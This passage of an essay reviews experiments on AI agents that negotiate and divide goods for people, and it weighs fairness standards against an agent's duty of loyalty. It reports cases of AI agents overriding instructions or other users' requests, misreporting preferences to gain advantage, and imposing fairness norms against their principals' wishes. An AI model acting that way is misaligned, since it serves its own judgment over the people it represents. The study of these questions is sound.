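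Delay still reduces the firm's payoff at the true rate. If the agents took until the fourth round to agree on that split, the firm's 69 per cent would be worth 0.69 × 0.8³, or about 35 per cent, slightly less than it would have got by being honest and settling at once. Liang and Xu, whose negotiations also involve private information, found that the best setting depends on the model and on whether it is buying or selling.

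The 90 per cent covers only the factors that the experiment varied, so it isn't a general measure of how much prompts matter. It would have been smaller if Liang and Xu had tried a narrower range of patience. The agents also knew each other's figures. An actual supplier doesn't see the buyer's brief and would have to infer the buyer's patience from its behaviour.

Liang and Xu also tested prompts that allowed numerical offers but no conversation. When GPT-5 mini bargained with a copy of itself, this restriction raised the buyer's share from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent. The second figure alone is therefore weak evidence that the model prefers equal splits. With Google's mid-tier and strongest models, the restriction helped the seller instead, so a firm can't assume that preventing its agent from talking will make it bargain harder. Removing all mention of the cost of delay made negotiations longer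 but left the main differences between models in place.

Other work that Liang and Xu cite supports the idea that a brief's contents affect the split. Liu and Ning found that models divided the surplus differently when the prompt changed the agents' roles or the description of their relationship. Chen and Huang found that models acting as suppliers and bargaining with human retailers needed an explicit minimum profit to behave stably.

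Clear goals also help when several people's agents have to share something. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four settings with simulated users. Groups did worse in all four with a separate agent for each user than with one agent for everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests. When the agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results, perhaps because an agent that knows how important each request is doesn't have to guess how to divide the money.

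In a group food order, Paliskara and colleagues got better results from a software rule that blocked agents from placing the order until they had read their messages. This rescued more failed orders than running them again. A hard rule doesn't depend on how the model interprets its instructions. For their weakest models, Liang and Xu recommend a similar automatic check that a contract is profitable before the agent can accept it. Such a check can stop a delegate from selling the $12,000 car for $11,500, but it can't make the delegate hold out for $13,500 when the buyer offers $12,500.

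### Why the experiments disagree

Whether the model or the instructions seem to matter more depends partly on how much each varies in the experiment. Suppose the best model earns $10 more than the worst with the same instructions, and the best instructions earn $10 more than the worst with the same model. A researcher who tests the best and worst models with two fairly similar sets of instructions will correctly conclude that the model matters more in that experiment. Another who tests one model with instructions from a hundred people will correctly conclude the opposite about theirs.

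| Experiment | Who wrote the instructions | What differed between agents | Larger influence on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Deal | Anthropic, from interviews by Claude | Opus or Haiku; styles that participants requested | Model |
| Project Swap | Anthropic | Model; ruthless or cooperative goal | Model |
| *Agentic Interactions* | The participants | The author of the instructions | Author |
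| Liang and Xu | The researchers | Nine models; patience and other settings | Stated patience |

Anthropic's way of preparing the briefs probably also reduced their influence. In Project Deal, Claude asked everybody about the same matters, so people could give a price or a limit they would otherwise have forgotten to mention. An interview like this can make up for poor machine fluency. In the experiment by Imas and colleagues, people wrote their own instructions, and a badly written brief went straight to the agent.

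The experiments also changed different parts of the brief. "Negotiate hard" describes a manner and leaves the tactics to the model. A patience of 0.95 is a number the agent can use whenever it compares an offer now with a better one later. Asking the agent to see that everyone gets a book changes its goal. The evidence so far suggests that goals and numbers affect an agent's behavior more than instructions about manner do, although no experiment has tested all three with the same model on the same task.

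Instructions are also better at changing what an agent aims for than how well it bargains. Haiku's owner presumably wanted more than $35 for the ruby, and as far as anyone can tell, Haiku wasn't trying to be kind to the buyer. It opened low and then came down. Telling it to be tougher might not have helped if it couldn't judge what the ruby would fetch, but telling it to list the ruby at $60 very likely would have. Similarly, in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, buyers coached with the same advice still got very different shares of the surplus.

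If telling a delegate its goal doesn't help but giving it an opening price and a limit does, the delegate probably lacked skill. In Project Vend, the model agreed to end discounts and then brought them back. That looks more like the model overriding its instructions, though it may have lost track of its decision.

Anthropic could test whether style instructions affect prices by re-running Project Deal with each participant's asking prices unchanged and the request to be friendly or aggressive deleted from a random half of the briefs. Any difference in price between the two halves would then come from the request, not from the kind of person who makes it or the value of what they own. Running the same test with other developers' models would show whether the weak effect of style is specific to Claude.

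## Equal money and equal benefit

Most experiments on delegates involve dividing cash, which makes an equal split easy to define. A dollar buys the same things for either side, so half the money is roughly half the benefit. But the same machine time, holiday dates or household goods can be worth far more to one person than to another. To divide these fairly, a delegate has to decide what should be equal, and reasonable standards conflict.

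### Ten hours on a machine

Suppose two principals, A and B, share a machine that is available for 10 hours. An hour is worth $30 to A and $10 to B, and neither can use the machine until they agree on how to divide the hours.

| Standard | Hours for A | Hours for B | Benefit to A | Benefit to B | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours | 5 | 5 | $150 | $50 | $200 |
| Equal benefit | 2.5 | 7.5 | $75 | $75 | $150 |
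| Largest total | 10 | 0 | $300 | $0 | $300 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 5 | 5 | $150 | $50 | $200 |

If A gets h hours, equal benefit requires 30h = 10(10 − h), so h is 2.5. The largest total gives A everything, because each hour that moves from B to A adds $20. The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the division with the largest product of the two gains. It measures each gain from what that person would have without a deal, which here is nothing:

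30h × 10(10 − h) = 300h(10 − h)

This is largest when h is 5.

Dividing the hours equally gives B a third of A's benefit, equalizing the benefit produces only half of the possible $300, and maximizing the total leaves B with nothing. A's delegate could sincerely argue that A should get all 10 hours, and B's delegate could sincerely argue that A should get 2.5, so telling both of them to be fair wouldn't settle how to divide the hours.

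A payment can remove most of the conflict. If A takes all 10 hours and pays B $150, each ends up with $150. This deal gives the largest total and equal benefits. It is also the Nash solution when payments are possible, because two gains that add up to $300 have the largest product when they are equal. Compared with splitting the hours equally, A gains the same amount and B gains three times as much. A delegate that halves the hours without considering a payment misses this deal.

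### Why the Nash solution needs no common scale

*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) sets out the four conditions from which Nash derived his solution. Only the product rule meets all four. The first condition is that no other available outcome may be better for one side without being worse for the other. The second is that two people in identical positions must get the same. The third and fourth are that the result must not change when options the two sides wouldn't have chosen are taken away, or when one person's utility is measured on a different scale.

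The condition about scales comes from how economists measure utility. They can give a person's best outcome a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. Another outcome then scores 0.6 if the person finds it exactly as attractive as a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the worst. These scores describe the person's choices completely, but they don't show whether a score of 1 is a bigger benefit for A than for B.

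In the machine example, counting A's benefit in cents while B's stays in dollars makes the product 100 times larger for every possible division, so the product is still largest when A gets 5 hours. Equal benefit, however, would now require 3,000h = 10(10 − h), which gives A about two minutes. This mismatch is easy to notice with cents and dollars, but satisfaction and relief have no labelled units to show that two scales differ. The equal-benefit standard therefore needs some way of comparing the two people's benefits.

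People do seem to compare benefits when they can. In *Two-person bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) tested Nash's conditions experimentally. In one part, ten pairs of students each divided 60 poker chips, worth 1 cent apiece to one player and 2 cents apiece to the other. Nydegger and Owen predicted 30 chips each, as the Nash solution requires. All ten pairs instead gave 40 chips to the player whose chips were worth 1 cent and 20 to the other, so that each got 40 cents.

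What people know about each other also matters. In an earlier experiment that Roth and Malouf review, pairs divided lottery tickets, and a player's share of the tickets was their chance of winning a personal prize. In one game the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75, the same three-to-one ratio as in the machine example. When both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 35 percentage points more of the tickets on average. A gap of 50 points would have equalised their expected winnings. When the players knew only their own prize, they divided the tickets almost evenly. (There were 11 pairs in the first group and 8 in the second.)

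The players may have split the tickets evenly because they bargained as Nash's theory predicts, or because the tickets were the only thing they could both see. Roth and Malouf's follow-up experiment is evidence against Nash's theory, because it found systematic violations of the theory's condition about scales even when players had only partial information.

A delegate may be in a similar position to players who know only one prize. It may not even know its own principal's values well, since Claude ranked pairs of books correctly only 61 per cent of the time in Project Swap. It is understandable that a delegate would halve the quantity it can see when it doesn't know what that quantity is worth.

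### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Even $75 each may not benefit A and B equally. Suppose A is a large company and B is a student who needs the machine for a degree project. B may value an hour at only $10 because B can't afford more, and $75 may matter much more to B than to A.

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparisons of this kind have no scientific basis. According to *Welfare Economics*, he held that every mind is inscrutable to others. He admitted making such comparisons himself but thought they were closer to value judgements than to statements of fact.

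Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that people make these comparisons all the time. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert may ask which friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi supposes that the same psychological laws govern everybody's satisfactions, and that tastes differ because of genes, education and experience. Anyone who knew the laws and the differences could work out how much each friend would enjoy the concert. Nobody knows them well, so people often get these comparisons wrong, especially when judging someone whose background is very different from their own, but the comparisons still have meaning.

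Harsanyi also distinguishes between comparing people's gains and comparing how well off they are overall. The equal-benefit and largest-total standards compare gains, meaning how much the machine improves each side's position. A delegate that favours the student because students are poor is comparing how well off the two sides are overall, which requires knowing much more about them than how they would use the machine.

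Harsanyi's reply is convincing enough to make equal benefit a usable standard for something as ordinary as machine time. But Robbins's doubt still matters in practice, because a delegate that counts a company's $75 and a student's $75 as equal is making a moral assumption on behalf of its principal, who may not share it.

### When A can misstate what an hour is worth

So far, both delegates have known what an hour is worth to each side. In practice, someone has to ask A, and A has a reason to give a low figure. If A declares a value of v dollars an hour and B truthfully declares $10, the equal-benefit rule sets v·h = 10(10 − h), so A gets:

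h = 100 / (v + 10)

| Value that A declares | A's hours | A's true benefit | B's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 (the truth) | 2.5 | $75 | $75 |
| $20 | 3.3 | $100 | $67 |
| $10 | 5 | $150 | $50 |
| $5 | 6.7 | $200 | $33 |

The two reported benefits are equal in every row. A doubles its true benefit by claiming that an hour is worth $10, and B can misreport in the same way. An honest delegate that reports $30 would cost A $75 compared with one that reports $10.

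The largest-total rule rewards the opposite lie. If B claims that an hour is worth $31, B gets all 10 hours. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* points out that players can easily manipulate this rule by rescaling the utilities they declare. Rescaling doesn't change the Nash solution, because a false hourly value multiplies the product for every division by the same number. But A could falsely claim that it would make $90 elsewhere if the talks failed, and the Nash solution would then give it 6.5 hours.

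Language-model agents can misreport in this way. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that ranked possible partners under different matching rules. Under the Boston mechanism, a well-known rule that rewards some false rankings, the agents that misreported got partners they liked better. Under a more complicated rule, misreporting often left them worse off. The agents knew everyone's preferences, which made a useful lie easier to find than it would be in most negotiations.

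Halving the hours avoids the problem because it uses neither side's figure. That is a good practical reason to halve them when the values are private and hard to check, but it doesn't make the result fair to B.

### Models as impartial dividers

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested which standards models follow when they divide goods among other people. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. The study compared their answers to ten problems with those of economics and law students, who had answered the same problems in a questionnaire for *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007).

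Each problem lists how much two or three people value each of three to six goods. Each good must go to one person or be thrown away. Three problems also include a little money. The model answers each problem 100 times, choosing whatever it considers fairest, and the prompt says there are no correct answers. The divider gets nothing in eight of the ten problems.

The next table shows the percentage of answers that met each standard. One answer can meet several.

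| Divider | Equal benefit | Envy-free | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7 | 43.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 40.9 | 24.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 51.1 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9 | 38.6 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5 | 25.8 | 36.2 |

"Equal benefit" here means the smallest possible gap between the best-off and worst-off person. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have somebody else's share. As Herreiner and Puppe point out, envy-freeness depends only on each person's own preferences, so it doesn't require comparing how much different people benefit. Equal machine hours are envy-free too, even though A benefits three times as much as B.

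People were about four times as likely as the models to equalise benefits. The difference was even larger in a problem with three goods and 5 units of money. One way to divide the goods gives the three people benefits of 45, 40 and 45, and giving all the money to the second person brings everyone to 45 with nothing wasted. People chose this division in 55.1 per cent of their answers, GPT-4o in 8 per cent, Gemini in 2 per cent, and Claude and Llama in none.

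### Why models halve cash but don't equalise benefits

These results are hard to reconcile with the even splits of cash in other experiments. A model that generally avoids inequality should equalise benefits as well as money.

One reason is that equalising benefits is much harder than splitting money. Splitting $100 evenly takes one division. With four goods and three people, there are 256 ways to give each good to someone or discard it, and sometimes only one makes everyone equally well off. Hosseini and Khanna found that models tended to give out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, which rarely leads to equal benefits.

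They also asked the models outright for an allocation that everyone would value equally. GPT-4o found one 37 per cent of the time in one problem and at most 16 per cent in the three others. No other model exceeded 12 per cent in any of the four problems. When asked for the largest total instead, Claude found it at least 85 per cent of the time, so it could follow an instruction about fairness or efficiency when the calculation was easier.

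Models that choose from a short menu of allocations don't have to search for the equal one. Given a menu, GPT-4o chose the equal allocation more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70 per cent of the time in four of them. These two models apparently preferred equality but couldn't find it unaided. Gemini and Llama almost never chose the equal allocation, even from a menu. When all five options were unequal, Gemini picked one worth 92, 45 and 20 to the three people in 93 per cent of cases, although other options had much smaller gaps, so a lack of skill at finding more equal allocations doesn't fully explain its choices.

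Splitting cash equally also leaves the total unchanged, whereas dividing goods equally can leave everyone worse off. In one problem, one division is worth 45 to each of three people, and another is worth 48, 60 and 52. About a third of people chose the equal division, while GPT-4o and Claude most often chose the one that was better for all three. It is hard to call the models' choice less fair to anyone. Llama most often chose a division worth 48, 20 and 97, which is much harder to defend.

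The human answers are an imperfect standard. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) cites recent studies in which people generally favoured stricter fairness criteria but often struggled to tell them apart from weaker versions.

The divider's position also differs because nobody can refuse its decision, so it has no strategic reason to be generous. The prompt's wording matters as well. When Hosseini and Khanna asked for the "most desirable" allocation, or just for an allocation, all four models switched to the one with the largest total. A delegate that did the same with the machine would give A all 10 hours.

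One of their extra problems directly shows the habit of halving. Two goods are worth 60 and 40 to both people, and there are 50 units of money. If each person gets one good, splitting the money 15 and 35 leaves them with 75 each. Every model except GPT-4o ignored the unequal goods and split the money 25 and 25, which leaves one person with 85 and the other with 65. The smaller models that traded one chip for one chip in the experiment by Qian and colleagues made a similar mistake.

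Some models also gave up benefits that did nobody else much good. In one of the two problems where the divider gets a share, people most often took two goods worth 60 to themselves. Gemini always settled for 40 and Claude did so 88 per cent of the time, throwing away a good that was worth 20 to the model and at most 4 to anyone else. A delegate that did this with its principal's goods would be wasteful rather than generous. (People made the same choice about 18 per cent of the time.)

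None of these habits was very stable. Requiring a particular answer format changed the most common answer in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude. With that format, Gemini gave one answer 99 times out of 100, but only 7 times when the goods were listed in a different order. Newer models may well search better, but that wouldn't determine which standard they should use.

A delegate can therefore impose a norm on its principal and still misjudge what is fair to the other side. Suppose A wants as much machine time as possible and B would accept 2 hours, but A's delegate insists on 5 hours each. Compared with giving B 2 hours, this loses A $90 and gains B only $30. If B thinks fairness means equal benefit, B still feels shortchanged, because B would need 7.5 hours to benefit as much as A. If A had kept 8 hours and paid B $40, A would have been $50 better off than with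 the even split, and B $10.

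## What people want from a delegate

In the machine example, the even split cost A $90 because A wanted as many hours as possible. Another principal might be ashamed to take 8 of the 10 hours and be glad that the delegate settled for 5. Giving something away is disloyal only if the principal would rather have kept it, and many people want their agent to treat others decently as well as to make money.

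### A price on breaking the norm

Fehr and Schmidt's formula describes people who dislike unequal payoffs. A person may instead dislike breaking a rule that everybody else accepts. Niszczota and Antoniou, in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, express this with a formula from earlier work by Fehr and Schurtenberger:

U = x − γ(c* − c)² if c is below c*, and U = x otherwise

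Here x is the money a person keeps, c is the amount they give, and c* is the amount the norm requires. The number γ is how much the person minds falling short. Because the formula squares the shortfall, giving slightly too little costs hardly anything and giving far too little costs a lot. Suppose a dictator has £10 and the norm is to give half:

| Gift | Utility if γ = 0.05 | Utility if γ = 0.25 | Utility if γ = 1 |
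|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 8.75 | 3.75 | −15 |
| £3 | 6.8 | 6 | 3 |
| £5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The best gift is 5 − 1/(2γ), or zero if that is negative, so the person with γ = 0.25 should give £3. A delegate that gives half leaves this person 1 unit below their best result, while a delegate that keeps all £10 leaves them 2.25 units below it, even though it earns them twice as much money. The person with γ = 0.05 does best by keeping everything, and an even split leaves them 3.75 units below that.

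A principal's γ may also change when an agent bargains for them. People might feel less ashamed of a selfish split if somebody else chose it, or they might take the norm more seriously when they write instructions in advance than when the money is in front of them. There is experimental evidence for both.

### Deciding through a programmed agent

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, had people play bargaining games either directly or through a simple computer agent. The agents in the first three experiments had no judgement of their own and did exactly what their users had specified. Participants believed that they were facing other participants or other participants' agents, but the counterparts actually followed a script.

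In the first experiment, 197 people each proposed how to divide 20 tickets in a lottery for $30. They played the ultimatum game and the impunity game. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses gets nothing but the proposer keeps their share, so the proposer has no strategic reason to be generous. Over the two games, people offered an average of 7.2 tickets (36 per cent) through an agent and 6.4 (32 per cent) directly. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043), so it is weak evidence on its own.

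The results for responders were clearer. When 198 people received offers of only 2 or 3 tickets out of 20, those who played directly accepted 62 per cent of these offers. Those who programmed an agent, by choosing "accept" or "reject" for every possible offer, accepted 39 per cent. The people who programmed agents also felt more distant from the other player, which many researchers would expect to make people care less about fairness.

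de Melo and colleagues suggest that people who must decide every case in advance look for a consistent rule, and that a fairness norm provides one. They tested this on 300 people by adding a group who filled in the same list of decisions without any agent. This group accepted 46 per cent of the mean offers, compared with 45 per cent for people with agents and 60 per cent for people who decided on the spot. Deciding in advance seems to produce the effect, whether or not software then carries out the decision.

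This explanation fits refusals better than it fits offers. Proposers programmed only one offer per game, so they had no list of cases to make consistent. The experiment with 300 people also didn't include proposers.

In the last experiment, 96 people sold a consignment of mobile phones, bargaining over price, warranty and financing. The buyer's first offer was worth 30 points out of a possible 760, and later ones were only slightly better, but a seller who made no deal got no lottery tickets. Some sellers trained an agent by responding to example offers, and the researchers told them it would use machine learning to handle new ones. These sellers reached a deal 23 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for sellers who negotiated directly. They also conceded only 80 points on average, compared with 266.

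De Melo and colleagues count this as greater concern for fairness, but the sellers didn't know what a deal was worth to the buyer, so they couldn't tell an equal deal from an unequal one. Toughness explains the result just as well. In some earlier experiments that the paper cites, people programmed their agents to be more demanding than they were themselves, while in others there was no difference.

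A principal's instructions to a language-model delegate may therefore be tougher than the principal would be in person. If the delegate gives way, it may act much as the principal would have, while still disobeying the written instructions.

### Hiring somebody else to be selfish

People can also use an agent to be less generous. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired another person to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when an agent decided, often close to nothing. Hamman and colleagues argue that people delegate partly to avoid direct responsibility for selfish behaviour.

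The two sets of results are compatible because the principals delegated different things. In the experiments by de Melo and colleagues, users chose the offer themselves and the agent only delivered it, so they had nobody else to blame for a stingy one. A principal who hires a person to choose the amount can keep hiring someone who shares very little, without ever having to name a stingy figure. An agent who wants to be hired again therefore has a reason to share very little.

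The norm formula can represent both effects. If hiring an agent lowers a principal's γ from 0.25 to 0.05, the best gift falls from £3 to nothing. If writing a rule in advance raises γ from 0.25 to 0.5, the best gift rises to £4. Neither study estimated γ, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

An agent may also deflect other people's anger away from its principal. De Melo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and colleagues in which consumers reacted less angrily when a drug company raised a price through an intermediary than when it did so directly. This could be useful to a principal who wants to treat others unfairly but still look fair.

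A user can tell a language-model delegate exactly what to offer, as in "offer 40 per cent", or leave that decision to the model with an instruction like "get me a good deal". In the second case, the user need never learn how little the other side received. A vague goal can also let people cheat through a machine without asking it to. The delegate can't tell from the instruction alone whether the user trusts it to behave decently or hopes for a ruthless result that they would be embarrassed to request.

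### What people think others would approve of

Niszczota and Antoniou asked how people judge a language model that divides money or refuses an offer on somebody's behalf. In their first experiment, run in September 2025, a representative sample of 1,153 people in the UK rated all eleven whole-pound ways of splitting £10 in the dictator game. Half rated them as choices made by a person, and the rest as choices made by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision.

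In the second experiment, a month later, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it was to refuse each possible offer in the ultimatum game. One group judged a person refusing another person's offer, one judged a person refusing a model's offer, and one judged a model refusing a person's offer.

The four answers were scored from −1 ("very socially inappropriate") to 1 ("very socially appropriate") in steps of 0.67. The table shows how much the average rating changed when a model replaced a person. An asterisk marks a change too small to distinguish from zero after correction for the number of tests.

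| Amount for the other player, out of 10 | Model makes the dictator split | Model refuses the offer for its user | Person refuses a model's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.11* | −0.09* |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.08* | −0.07* |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.09* | −0.04* |
| 3 | −0.18 | −0.06* | +0.01* |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.02* | +0.08* |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06* | +0.06* |
| 6 | −0.12 | +0.05* | +0.12 |
| 7 | −0.10 | +0.01* | +0.12 |
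| 8 | −0.06* | +0.02* | +0.15 |
| 9 | −0.05* | 0.00* | +0.17 |
| 10 | +0.07* | −0.01* | +0.17 |

In the dictator game, people considered the equal split the most appropriate choice for both a person and a model. But they rated eight of the eleven splits as less appropriate when a model chose them. The average drop was 0.16 for splits that favoured the dictator and 0.05 for splits that favoured the recipient. Even the largest drop was less than a third of a step on the scale.

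Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people particularly dislike stingy machines. That fits the difference between selfish and generous splits, but it doesn't explain why the equal split lost 0.20, more than almost any other. People may also object to a machine making this decision at all, and mind less when the recipient gets a generous share. Most people consider an even split right, but they approve less of a machine that chooses it than of a person who does.

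Niszczota and Antoniou had expected people to disapprove when a model refused an offer for its user. They found no significant difference between how people judged a model's refusal and a person's, either overall or for any single offer. People may slightly disapprove when the model refuses an offer of zero, where the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.20 to −0.01. Still, people seem fairly comfortable with a delegate that turns down an unfair offer, even though this costs its user money, but the user might not be.

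The last column is most relevant to generous delegates. People thought it more acceptable to refuse a generous offer when it came from a model, but no more acceptable to refuse a stingy one. Niszczota and Antoniou think this reflects a norm that a model shouldn't give away too much of its user's money.

Their first experiment doesn't support that interpretation. People rated a model that gave away all £10 no lower than a person who did so, and nearly twice as many gave this split their highest rating when the dictator was a model rather than a person. Another explanation for the second result is that people may see a model's offer of 8 out of 10 as a mistake and think it decent not to profit from it.

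Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common answer in their group, so all of these ratings are predictions of what others would approve of. They don't show what people would choose for themselves. Niszczota and Antoniou mention earlier research on self-driving cars, in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice the driver to save more lives but didn't want to own one. Someone could likewise think delegates should split money evenly and still pick a tougher one to negotiate their own rent.

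Approval may not predict how counterparties behave, either. In a repeated ultimatum game run by Borthakur and colleagues (cited by Niszczota and Antoniou), people refused low offers more often when they came from an AI than when they came from a person, but refused generous offers from an AI less often.

### When a person stands behind the agent

People may bargain differently with an agent than with the principal it represents. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) tested this in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, a laboratory experiment in Osaka in which 78 participants bargained with each other or with GPT-5.4.

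Each pair had up to three stages to divide 100 points. The first player made an offer, the second could refuse and make a counter-offer, and the first could refuse that and make a final offer. Each stage of delay reduced the first player's payoff by 40 per cent and the second player's by 60 per cent. If both players cared only about their own points, the first would offer 16 at the start. In the last stage the first player could claim all 100 points, which would be worth 60 to them a stage earlier. The second player would therefore have to offer 60 in the middle stage and keep 40, which would be worth 16 to them at the start.

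People opened with an average offer of 41.7 points when they faced another person and 38.2 when they faced the AI. In a third group, the AI's points could determine another participant's pay. This didn't make people more generous (their average offer was 38.3), but it did make them more willing to accept an unequal offer from the AI. They accepted 97.6 per cent of opening offers below half, compared with 86.0 per cent when nobody could benefit from the AI's points.

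GPT-5.4 nearly always opened by offering 40 and keeping 60. That offer was worth about 52 points at the lower acceptance rate and 59 at the higher one, ignoring anything the model might get after a refusal. A principal who cares only about money might therefore gain by making it obvious that the agent represents a real person.

The acceptance result has some weaknesses. Each group had only 26 people, and the simple comparison treats several decisions by the same person as independent. Fu and colleagues also told the third group only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so these participants had to work out that the AI opposite them might be earning money for somebody else.

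The payment rule makes the result more convincing. Participants in the third group had only an even chance that their own points would count towards their pay, so refusing an unfair offer on principle cost them less on average, yet they refused less often.

People seem to make lower offers to an agent even when it bargains for another person. De Melo and colleagues told proposers that the agents represented other participants, but in both experiments proposers still offered agents less than they offered people who played directly, by 3 to 5 per cent of the total. A delegate could therefore look like a poor negotiator even though its principal would have got a better offer by bargaining the same way.

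GPT-5.4 also made some choices that would suit hardly any principal. It refused 41 opening offers from people, and in 40 of these cases its counter-offer would have left it with less than it had just turned down. On average, it offered the person between 58 and 59 points, which would leave it with about 42, worth 17 after the delay. A principal who wanted money should have taken the first offer, and one who wanted to punish a stingy proposer would hardly offer them more than half. The model probably failed to account properly for how much the delay would reduce the value of its points.

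### Keeping the final say

Principals may also care how much control they keep. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play the three-player chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues used. Each person played three games, with a different kind of help in each. An advisor suggested a move the player could edit, a coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a delegate acted without asking for approval. All three used the same Gemini model, and players could ignore the help on any turn.

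Afterwards, 44 per cent said they would choose the advisor for future games, 19 per cent the delegate and 15 per cent the coach. Another 21 per cent wanted no AI help. One player who chose the advisor liked still having "full control", while one who chose the delegate preferred "that someone else make the decision".

Groups gained most when they had access to the delegate. Their total gain was 8.4 percentage points closer to the maximum than that of earlier groups without AI, compared with 2.6 points closer with the coach and 0.6 with the advisor. The delegate result is only suggestive, because it is no longer statistically significant after correction for the three comparisons (adjusted p = 0.10).

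Whether the delegate helped the person who used it is even less certain. Players without AI scored 0.179 on average, people who used the delegate to make offers scored 0.201, and people in the same games who never used it for an offer scored 0.218. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's better proposals improved the market for everybody, but acknowledge that stronger bargainers may have chosen to make their own offers.

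The researchers attribute the preference for the advisor mainly to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. But the players couldn't have known that the algorithm performed better, because the researchers deliberately didn't tell them. Choosing an advisor whose suggestions they could check was a sensible response to that uncertainty.

Players who asked the advisor for an offer sent it unchanged 71 per cent of the time. When they edited it, they made the trade smaller in 49 per cent of cases and larger in 37 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that making the trade smaller helps to build trust and maintain relationships. Caution explains it at least as well, because the players were strangers using animal names and a smaller trade isn't necessarily a fairer one.

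Some people may value control enough to give up a little money for it. If so, a measure of forgone payoff would count that money as a loss even though the principal chose to give it up. Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the delegate acts by default but the user has a short time to veto each decision. This would preserve some control, though users who felt obliged to check everything would save little effort.

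### Scoring delegates against their own principals

None of these studies measures what individual principals want and then scores their delegates on how well they follow it. Zhu and colleagues assigned each player's values, so the delegate never had to discover them. Most of the agents in the experiments by de Melo and colleagues carried out exact instructions, so they had no chance to misrepresent anyone. Anthropic's Project Swap came closer, but it checked only how well each agent knew its owner's taste in books.

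Comparing a model with the average person doesn't show whether it does what each principal wants. Suppose five principals would each give a stranger nothing out of $100 and another five would each give $50. A delegate that gives $25 on behalf of each principal matches their average, but is $25 off from what every one of them wants.

A better study would have people divide real money in the dictator and ultimatum games, then brief a delegate in their own words and let it make the same decisions for them. Researchers could report separately how often the delegate gave more than its principal gave and how often it gave less. Repeating the test without the brief would show how much of any error came from the model's defaults.

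It would be difficult to decide which of a principal's choices to use as the standard. People in the experiment by de Melo and colleagues accepted 60 per cent of stingy offers on the spot but only 46 per cent when they decided in advance, and neither figure obviously reflects their true preference. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that people disagree widely about which tactics a representative should use, and that interacting with an artificial agent can change their views dramatically. Some principals may not even want an agent that copies them. A person who always gives in when haggling might use a delegate because it won't. The study would therefore also have to ask people how they want the delegate to act, both before and after they see the results.

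## Defect or safeguard

Suppose that study found that a delegate gave strangers $20 more out of every $100 than its users would have. The developer could treat this as a fault and train the habit out of the model, or leave it in place because nobody looks after the strangers when a machine bargains against them. The case for removing the habit starts from what agents owe the people they act for.

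### What an agent owes its principal

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains an influential summary of the rules American courts have long applied to human agents. An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship, follow all lawful instructions, and not use the principal's property for a third party's purposes. An estate agent who took $5,000 off a house because the buyers seemed nice would be giving away the seller's money.

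These rules apply to legal persons, and a language model isn't one, so they can serve only as a standard of comparison. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, apply a similar standard to software. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, reveals those that remain, and puts the user's interests first. They expect that software could be more loyal than a doctor or lawyer, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect.

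In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, Owens and Law (2026), who work for an American advocacy group, want regulators to hold shopping agents to the duties of human ones. They point out that an estate agent can't represent both the seller, who wants the highest price, and the buyer, who wants the lowest. Their main worry is agents that steer customers towards whatever pays the developer. A fairness norm may earn the developer nothing, but an agent that counts the other side's gain as equal to its user's comes close to representing both sides. The user loses $20 whether the agent is favouring the developer or being fair to the other side.

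DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, strengthens the objection by distinguishing agents from trustees. DeMott, who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's agency rules, describes an agent as an extension of the principal, whereas a trustee decides what would be best for somebody else. An agent has to read instructions as the principal would want at the time, and the principal can step in and change them. She cites a 2013 case in which the US Supreme Court held that the campaigners behind a California ballot measure weren't agents of the state's people, partly because they answered to nobody about what to argue. A delegate that keeps splitting the money evenly after its user has told it to stop is unaccountable in the same way.

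But an agent can be loyal without getting every available dollar. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent has authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wishes, and many principals wish to be fair. In the British survey described earlier, people rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice, even when a model made it. If the user agrees with them, an agent that takes 80 per cent is being disloyal to the user.

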